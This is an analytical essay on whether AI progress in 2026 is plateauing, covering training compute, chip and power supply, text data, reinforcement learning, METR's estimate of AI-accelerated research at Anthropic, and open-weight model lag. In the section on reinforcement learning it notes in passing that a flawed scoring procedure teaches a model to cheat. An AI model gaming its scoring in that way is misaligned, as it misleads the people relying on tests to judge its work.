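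Anthropic's Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. The figure includes RL, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov, who comments in the thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more. He still cut his estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 series from 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about 25,000.

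This would change compute's estimated share of progress a good deal. Suppose outsiders' estimates of training compute were right for the models of two years ago but four times too high for the newest ones. Compute then grew 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Correcting the estimates doesn't change how capable the models are, so effective compute still grew 24-fold a year, and efficiency must have grown 12-fold. Compute's direct share of progress would fall from 44% to 22%, so a forecast based on training compute alone would miss most of what drives progress. If compute growth then dropped to 1.5-fold a year, progress would slow by 9%, not 31%.

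Anthropic may not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations in training"). *My picture of the present in AI* gives a broader but less firm estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of the total.

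Compute matters even when individual training runs are cheap. At 40% of an H100's top speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days and costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, enough for 29 such runs. Most of that money must have gone on experiments, smaller models and failed attempts, which lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

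### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of chips is still growing quickly, though less so than in 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips have also become better at running agents. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This matters for training too, because much of RL consists of running a model repeatedly on practice tasks.

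If the world's supply of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a developer whose compute grows 4-fold a year must increase its share of that supply 1.6-fold a year. If it started with a tenth of the supply, it would need every new chip in the world after about five years. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, about 15% slower than in the original example.

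Power is the nearest physical constraint. AI data centers had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index, as reported in The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*. If chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, roughly the recent rate, then growing computing capacity 2.5-fold a year would take 1.8 times as much power each year, or about 170 gigawatts after three years. That is about a third of average US electricity use. The United States probably can't build that much capacity in three years, and it has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, by Epoch AI's count in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

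Local opposition may limit data center construction sooner than a shortage of power stations. In November, US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a news article on the latest assessment by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Companies can build elsewhere, but moving takes time, and delays slow growth even if they never stop construction.

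The money needed depends on how fast companies try to increase their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, that increase in spending buys 2.5 times as much compute, which matches the growth of the world's chip supply. Continuing at that pace would cost one company about $165 billion in 2030. Increasing compute 4-fold a year instead would cost about $1.7 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of American output, which no company could raise without enormous revenue.

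People disagree about whether the revenue will come. According to the Stanford study, AI "is not yet paying its way" and its effects do not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. Investors have so far paid in advance. They could stop for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a rise in interest rates.

### Human-written text

Text runs out more slowly than people often assume, because developers don't need ten times the text for ten times the compute. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter and each token. The cheapest way to reach a given loss is to use roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so

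tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, and a run four times as large would use only twice as many. Estimates of the usable public text are commonly a few hundred trillion tokens. On these numbers, a company could increase its compute about a hundredfold before it needed most of the public text.

However, companies want models that are cheap to run, so they train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends. Patel and Han say the ratio of text to model size at leading companies may be up to 100 times higher than recommended. At that ratio, the same 10²⁶ operations would require 180 trillion tokens, and text would already be scarce. Training on the same text many times is a poor substitute for more text. According to evidence they cite, many passes over a small, carefully filtered collection do worse than fewer passes over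 a larger, rougher one.

The remaining source is text written by AI, which Patel and Han did not test. They say that if it helps only a little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, but that they have no particular reason to expect this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, which is hard to explain if text was short that year. The evidence is weaker for prose than for code, because OpenAI measured code, which AI can write and check in any quantity.

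### Was reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

RL needs its own kind of data, called environments. Each one is a practice task with a procedure for scoring attempts, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. People have to design most environments, and a flawed scoring procedure teaches the model to cheat. Epoch AI identifies building environments as a likely limit on how quickly RL can grow.

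Its larger argument is arithmetic. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Then they found methods that made extra RL compute at least as useful as the same proportional increase in pretraining. Tripling a 1% item costs almost nothing. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has developers scaling this later stage 10-fold every four months. With pretraining fixed at 100 units, the costs would be:

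| Month | RL compute | Total compute | Rise in total over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

In the first eight months, RL compute grows a hundredfold while total compute doubles. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. Its growth drops from 1,000-fold a year to perhaps 2.5-fold, which is about 87% slower on a logarithmic scale. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the faster pace could not last much more than a year. The company would keep its gains from the switch, but further gains would come more slowly.

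The same argument explains why OpenAI could build GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though a company can make this kind of saving only once. Epoch AI roughly estimates that spending $2 million on the new methods let a company cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance.

The year is now up, and overall progress has not slowed. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's gains on the AECI slowed after o3, even though its pretraining was improving much faster by 2026. Epoch AI may well have been right about RL, and the recovery in pretraining may have hidden part of the slowdown.

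Anthropic's progress provides a second test. If Anthropic got the same boost from RL as OpenAI but about a year later, as nostalgebraist suspects, and the boost was a one-time gain, its progress should start to slow in 2026 or 2027. If its pace holds through 2027 without a matching rise in compute or a faster fall in pretraining loss, then probably either the boost was not a one-time gain or AI's own contribution to research is making up for the fading boost.

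### Where the forecasters disagree

A panel of 12 experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published the Stanford study on 10 November 2026. The panel says scaling drove the main advances of the past five years and is now reaching its limits. Good new data is getting scarce, and the compute for leading models has become too expensive. The panel thinks the next gains will come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

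Others expect growth to continue for years. In 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, at least for a while, because companies were still adding chips faster than they were enlarging their training runs. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. McCandlish thinks progress may even speed up without much larger runs, as AI takes on more of the research.

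The panel and Anthropic agree that algorithms matter, and the panel's "next phase" resembles what Anthropic says has already happened. They disagree about whether progress depends on the size of the largest training run or on a company's whole research budget. If it depends on the largest run, the panel's limits are serious, because a single run needs a great deal of text and a great many chips in one place. If it depends on the budget, a limit on the largest run matters much less, since a run of 10²⁶ operations takes only a few percent of that budget. Kaplan's figures are evidence that progress depends on the budget, at least for Anthropic.

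That shifts the risk to the research budget, which has to grow 1.8-fold a year and so depends on investors, power supplies and voters. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, slower growth in that budget would also slow improvements in algorithms. Nobody has yet observed a leading company whose total compute stayed flat for a year or two while its researchers kept working. Until that happens, the estimates of how much a compute slowdown would reduce progress, from 9% to 71% in the examples above, rest mainly on assumptions about how far researchers can get without more chips.

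## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with other industries is that AI models now do part of the research that produces better AI models. In May 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had written 80% of the code the company merged. In the industries behind the base rates, such as cars, airliners and light bulbs, people did all the research, so progress slowed as the easy improvements ran out, unless companies hired more researchers. If each generation of models makes researchers more productive, AI could avoid or postpone that slowdown.

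In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better successor. The AI industry calls this process recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a skeptical essay, traces today's talk of an "intelligence explosion" to Good's argument. But models can speed up research without meeting Good's standard if they do a useful share of the work.

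### Chip-design software

Computer chips are a partial exception to the rule that products do not design their successors. Intel's engineers laid out the 4004, a 1971 microprocessor with about 2,300 transistors, by hand. From the 1980s on, programs took over most of the placing and wiring, and other programs turned a written description of what a circuit should do into a circuit design. These programs ran on computers built from the previous generation of chips, so each generation helped design the next. Nobody could lay out the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 without such programs.

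That feedback has run for about forty years without raising the pace. Transistor counts kept to their long-run growth rate only because chip companies kept adding researchers. In the late 1990s, when counts were rising unusually quickly, transistors per chip grew 58% a year and each designer's output grew 21%, according to the American industry's roadmaps. At those rates, design teams would have had to grow by about 31% a year to fill each new chip with original circuits. Firms avoided much of that hiring by reusing old circuits and filling the space with memory, which is repetitive and easy to design.

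Chip design software could not raise the pace by itself because manufacturers still had to print smaller transistors. AI research has no exact equivalent of the chip factory. A company can use a better training method in its next run without building a new plant, and agents can already do a wider range of research work than layout software could. But researchers have to test their ideas on chips, which are scarce. The chip industry's history therefore makes it reasonable to expect, before seeing other evidence, that automating one step of research will help maintain the old pace without raising it much.

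### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding k times faster. If every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, then

speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

If coding is half of a researcher's work, speeding it up 10 times makes the researcher 1.8 times as productive. Instant coding would only double the researcher's productivity, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The maximum speedup rises as AI takes on more kinds of work. It is 5 times if people must still do a fifth of the original work, and 20 times if they must do a twentieth.

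Proportions are rarely fixed, though. A researcher who can get code for almost nothing might run twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the formula becomes

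speed-up = (0.5 + 0.5 k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this formula breaks down, and the speed-up is simply the square root of k.

| Coding becomes | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 times faster | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Free | 2 | 4 | no limit | no limit |

Whether automated coding has a low ceiling therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI research.

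Research progress depends on compute as well as labor, so a gain in labor alone speeds it up by a smaller factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses the overall gain in labor as an uplift. An uplift of 4 means the company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with staff who did four hours of work in every hour without them. If software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, an uplift of 4 with the same chips speeds it up only 2.1 times, and an uplift of 10 speeds it up 3.5 times.

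Progress also comes from bigger training runs, and AI coding does little to speed up their growth. In the earlier example, training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold. Doubling the overall pace without faster compute growth would require algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast, which would take a labor uplift of about 6.4. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar range of 4 to 9 by giving labor and compute equal weight.

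### Why a speed-up can fade

A new research tool can speed up progress for a while and then lose its effect, even if everyone goes on using it. Suppose algorithms had been improving steadily because growth in staff and chips just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. An AI tool then doubles research output overnight and gets no better after that. Algorithms improve twice as fast at first, so researchers reach the harder ideas sooner, and the pace falls back. If t is the number of years since the tool arrived, the pace compared with the old one is

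1 / (1 − 0.5 e^(−nt))

where n is the growth rate of staff and research compute combined. If staff grow 1.6-fold a year and research compute 2.5-fold, n is about 0.67. The pace is then 1.34 times the old one after a year and 1.15 times after two. The company keeps everything it gained, but improves hardly any faster than before.

The uplift has to keep rising to hold the pace at double. In this example it would have to rise about 3.4-fold every year, so a company with an uplift of 4 now would need one of nearly 14 next year. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where she thinks the uplift needed is already around 10 because months of faster progress have used up easier ideas. If the uplift rose faster than needed because better models kept making research easier, progress would speed up further.

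### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A direct way to look for the feedback is to measure whether a company that uses AI heavily is improving its models faster. METR tried this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

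METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's older models scored too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

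Figures that Anthropic published in December allow a crude check of METR's estimate, and they fit it. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points a year on the AECI from June 2024 to February 2025, and about 26 a year from then until November 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. The scores are Anthropic's own, though, and cover only a few models.

METR's guess that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, is much harder to check. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other causes probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

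METR looked for possible bottlenecks, including computing power and data, and found nothing that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked, because Anthropic redacted details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

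In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) warns readers to keep in mind that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report, from August, had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company trying to exaggerate its pace would hardly have published the lower estimate. METR also had a reason to be cautious, because criticizing a company's redactions could lose it access later.

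### Was it AI, or more experiments?

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't cover those chips. If the labor uplift and research compute rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the gain in algorithms under the formula above. Fifty-five percent of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that less than half of the acceleration came from AI itself.

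If AI caused the purchase of the extra chips, it is fair to give it credit for those as well when explaining the past year. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because a company can buy more chips only while money and electricity allow. A speed-up that relied on extra experiments would weaken when the research budget stopped growing, even if the models kept getting better at research.

RL is another possible explanation for the faster pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute. Anthropic may have got the boost from RL about a year after OpenAI. But AI may be prolonging the boost by helping to make more of the practice tasks that RL needs. invertedpassion describes a $10 billion industry that pays experts to design such tasks, and argues that agents can now speed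 up every step, including interviewing the expert. That would also be a way for AI to speed up AI research, but a weaker one than models inventing new methods.

### The skeptics' objections

In a guest essay from 27 September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but claims that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, as his figures from OpenAI and Google suggest, and that large gains in AI's measured output bring sharply diminishing returns in progress. He also argues that ideas get harder to find and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep their pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The record in chips fits that last point well.

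A simple sum shows how his claim compares with METR's. Suppose each unit of progress makes research enough faster to bring s further units. Those bring s² more, and so on, for a total of

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

The feedback sustains itself only if s reaches 1. If today's feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. METR's central figures imply a higher s. If 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up came from AI, AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold, and s would be about 0.42. That is two to four times Naam's figure but still less than half of what a runaway would need. Both conversions are rough. The calculation assumes that the pace of progress has settled, so it understates s if the pace is still rising.

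Naam's essay also came out before METR's assessment, and one of his arguments was that there were no signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger known as thezvi, responds to METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says the public models alone can be read as showing no acceleration apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this reading is hard to maintain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The new evidence weakens his estimate more than his general argument, because a feedback loop can double the pace of progress for a year or two and still be too weak to run away.

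Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, also wrote in September, responding to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks the share of research that AI performs. He argues that handing a task to AI is a long way from automating it, that automating single tasks is a long way from automating the whole process, and that even an automated process may not speed up progress. His main evidence comes from software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet ship products only moderately faster, still need engineers, and have not clearly made the software better for its users. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and so to remain the bottleneck.

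He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed. AI could worsen the slowdown if every laboratory asks similar models for ideas and gets similar answers. The range of keywords in computer science papers has narrowed since 2017, which is consistent with this worry, though the narrowing began before researchers used chatbots.

METR's result partly addresses Narayanan's doubts about process and progress, because it measures how fast the models improved, not how many tasks Anthropic delegated. His doubts apply to it only insofar as benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress, which METR considers possible for messier work. The human bottleneck would limit the pace of research, but the limit might be high. If people must still do a tenth of the original work, research can go up to 10 times as fast even if AI can't substitute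 for any of that tenth. Narayanan also welcomes the bottleneck because it gives people places to check what the systems are doing.

Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, where he expected a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier but no fast takeoff. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with the skeptics but thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of self-improvement, not its direction. This describes Naam and Narayanan well, since neither gives a reason to expect AI assistance to stop helping, and so neither predicts a plateau.

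### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff each merged about 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated by how much. If coding was half of the job and σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is 1, a person's output rises with the square root of the code, so 8 times the code means 2.8 times the research. He found that the answer hardly changes for other values of σ. If neither kind of work could substitute for the other, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so producing 8 times as much code would have required an enormous speed-up per hour.

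Each line of code may be worth less than before. In a METR trial in 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. When code takes less effort to write, people are also tempted to write things they would never have bothered with. One of Kwa's colleagues thought the models might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of the extra code might have little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, and an uplift of 1.6. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely, and his central estimate is about 2.5 for coding alone.

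These estimates are far below the uplift of 6 or more that would double the overall pace. The figures may still be compatible, because Anthropic got better internal models between the spring and October, and AI also helps with work other than coding. Cotra says Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. But self-reports are weak evidence: in the 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The gap could equally mean that more experiments and the late boost from RL explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. Until someone explains the gap, METR's estimate that Anthropic sped up deserves more confidence than its estimate of how much of the speedup came from AI.

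### Telling lasting feedback from a temporary boost

An acceleration in 2026 does not rule out a plateau later. AI's contribution could stop growing, and progress would then slow, as in the example above. If growth in research compute fell at the same time, progress could become slower than before AI assistance began, because researchers would already have used up the easier ideas. If current methods have a ceiling, faster research would bring developers to it sooner. On a logistic curve, doubling the speed halves the time left before the curve bends. Cotra starts from the same evidence and warns that compounding could lead to superintelligence within a year, but that assumes none of these things happens soon.

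Some of the explanations will become easier to tell apart over time. If a one-time boost doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, that pace should fall to about a third above the old one within a year. If Anthropic is still improving its models twice as fast at the end of 2027, without faster growth in compute or headcount, a one-time boost will be hard to believe as the explanation.

The uplift should also keep rising. By Kwa's square-root rule, Anthropic's coding uplift rose from 1.6 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.8 in the second quarter of 2026, a pace of 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold the example requires. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the pace was only 1.9-fold a year. Two quarters of line counts are too few to settle the question, but a few more years of them, adjusted for wordy code, could be enough.

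OpenAI also relies heavily on AI for its research, so any strong feedback from AI to research speed should show up there too. Yet its models' gains on the AECI slowed after o3. A fading boost from RL may have masked the feedback, but the lack of acceleration is still the best public reason to suspect that part of Anthropic's speed-up is specific to Anthropic.

The most informative test would be an experiment inside a company. Managers could randomly assign half of a set of research projects the newest internal model and the other half the previous one, then compare how much each group improves a training method with the same number of chips. If they repeated this with every new model, a gap that stayed wide or grew would indicate lasting feedback. If the gap shrank while the models' benchmark scores kept rising, something other than the models' ability would be holding research back. Doubling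 the chips for some projects in each group would show whether compute was the limit.

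## Weighing the signs together

Nobody outside an AI company can run that experiment, so outsiders have to combine public signs, each of which can mislead. Another useful sign is how far the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Developers of open-weight models copy the leaders' methods, and some train on the leaders' outputs, so they should catch up if the leaders stall.

### How far open-weight models trail

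Analysts usually measure the lag in months, by checking how long ago a closed model first scored as well as today's best open-weight model. This figure is slow to reflect a stall. Suppose the leaders gain 2 points a month on some index and the followers trail by four months, or 8 points. The leaders then stop improving while the followers keep gaining 2 points a month. After two months the gap has shrunk to 4 points, but the lag is still four months, because the leaders reached the followers' current score four months earlier. The lag stays at four months until the followers catch up, and then it vanishes. The gap in points is therefore a better warning, though it too may close slowly, because followers who rely on copying will have less to copy.

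Epoch AI measured the lag on the ECI up to October 2025, and again for the first five months of 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used another broad index. The figures for hacking skills come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings.

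| Measured by | Period | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ, so a difference of a month or two between rows means little. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If it required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. The lag also grows by a day every day between open releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

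The gap in points has not closed either. It averaged about 7 ECI points up to October 2025 and 8 in early 2026. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 in December, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, about what the leaders had scored three months earlier.

A shrinking lag on public tests alone would be weak evidence of a stall, because developers can tune their models to those tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private programming test that CAISI had written, they scored 42% and 78%.

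Open models have also caught up before without a plateau following. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew level with GPT-4o in December 2024, after a period in which the leading models had barely improved on GPT-4. OpenAI had spent that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster while it worked on reasoning models, and it had released o1-preview three months before open models caught up. Open models can also catch up faster while the leaders are advancing quickly. By the paper's count, they have matched the first closed model of each new era in about half the time they needed in the previous one.

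### Nine signs

Each threshold below is a judgement call. Most require a change that lasts or appears at more than one company, so one odd release is not enough to meet them.

| Sign | Under a plateau | Under steady improvement | Under a discontinuity | Threshold | Commonest false alarm | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling slows | Doubling time holds | Doubling time drops, or a sudden jump | Several models in a row miss a six-month forecast by a factor of two | Too few long tasks left in the test | Doubles about every 3.6 months, faster than in 2025 |
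| ECI | Yearly gain shrinks | Yearly gain holds | Sudden step, then a new slope | Yearly gain halves or doubles | Training aimed at the kinds of task tested | About 20 points in a year, up from a pace of 13 |
| Pretraining loss | Flat across new training runs | Falls at its past pace | Falls much faster | Same change at two companies, over several runs | Several releases share one pretrained model | Falling faster, clearly at OpenAI and mildly at Anthropic |
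| Gains from RL | Shrink | Hold | Jump, as with o1 | Gains halve or double at two companies for a year | Newest pretrained models have had little RL so far | Possibly shrinking at OpenAI, unclear at Anthropic |
| Success on real work | Flat | Rises gradually | Jumps | No gain, or a doubling, from two new models in a row on the same tasks | Staff change which tasks they delegate | 35% on 4-to-8-hour tasks at OpenAI, up from 13% in March; 80% horizon barely changed |
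| Supply of compute | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Growth below 1.5-fold a year | One delayed data center | Growing about 2.5-fold a year |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Fades | Stays small | Keeps rising | Doubled pace lasts through 2027 without faster growth in chips or staff | One-time gain from RL | Anthropic about twice as fast, with AI's share disputed; no speed-up visible at OpenAI |
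| Attention in new open models | No change | No change | Share falls fast | A rival core component in half of new models | Many copies of one developer's design | 100%, a third of them hybrids |
| Gap between open and closed models | Closes | Holds | Widens | Half or double its usual size in points for six months, on private tests | Tuning for public tests | About 3 months on a public index, 6 to 7 in hacking |

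No sign has crossed its threshold for a plateau. Two come closest. Gains from RL may be shrinking at one company, and agents have become only a little more reliable on real work, though they succeed at long tasks much more often.

The sign closest to a discontinuity is the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, though OpenAI may only have been catching up. A single strong model is an even weaker sign. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Todd thought the most likely explanations for its lead were chance, catching up on certain tests, or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

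We can't tell a plateau from steady improvement by looking at compute or attention, but the supply of compute would help to show whether a flat time horizon came from limits in the technology or from a shortage of money or chips.

On this evidence, AI in late 2026 is much more likely to still be improving fast, with some acceleration, than to have plateaued. How much more likely depends on how many of the nine signs are independent.

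### Signs that share their evidence

Time horizons, the ECI and the AECI all lean towards tasks that a program can check, and companies also use such tasks for RL. A rise in all three would therefore be little stronger evidence against a plateau than a rise in one.

Several other rows use these scores indirectly. The estimated gain from RL is the part of a model's AECI gain that better pretraining doesn't explain, so an error in the AECI gain or the pretraining estimate changes it. The AECI is also the main public evidence for METR's estimate that Anthropic sped up. Epoch AI uses the ECI to measure the general lag of open-weight models.

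It is easy to count the same data twice. Todd compared Mythos Preview on two indexes and found it on trend on the ECI but well ahead of trend on the AECI, which had risen by about six months' worth of progress in two months. A reader replied that both figures came from Anthropic's scores, because someone had converted the AECI into ECI points.

Related measures can still differ in useful ways. The AECI had tracked METR's time horizons closely, so Todd used it to estimate that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours. METR then measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes.

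Pretraining loss, the supply of compute and the share of models that use attention are mostly independent of the test scores. OpenAI's figures on real work are partly independent, because its employees choose the tasks for their own purposes. The nine signs therefore give perhaps five independent pieces of evidence. The history of semiconductors suggests that revenue, Todd's favorite sign, is a poor guide to a plateau, although it would add another independent piece because companies cannot train a model to score well on it.

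### Starting from ignorance

Turning signs into a probability requires a starting point. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law.

The reasoning assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is a years old will end within s more years only if that fraction is greater than a/(a + s), so

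chance of ending within s years = 1 − a/(a + s)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, a is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and within seven years it is 50%. The "average" in this rule is a median. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance that a trend lasts extremely long.

Alexander concedes that the starting date is arbitrary, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, it is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If it began with the latest acceleration in the ECI, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, it is about 2.7 years old and has a 43% chance of ending by December 2028.

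A trend can also end because progress speeds up. By the strict wording of the rule, the trend that began in 2019 ended this way in 2024. The 22% therefore covers both slowdowns and accelerations, so the chance of a slowdown alone should be lower.

The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is doubtful too. People tend to start asking whether a trend will last once it has become too large to ignore. Someone who first hears of an epidemic when the hospitals are full is probably close to its peak, so the rule would give them far too long a forecast. Something similar could be true of AI if people became interested only once spending on it had grown enormous.

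Finally, we have other evidence, such as roughly how fast the supply of chips is growing. The rule is therefore useful mainly as a check on anyone who is very sure that a plateau will, or won't, arrive soon.

### Updating on two signs

Bayes' rule says how to revise such a figure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

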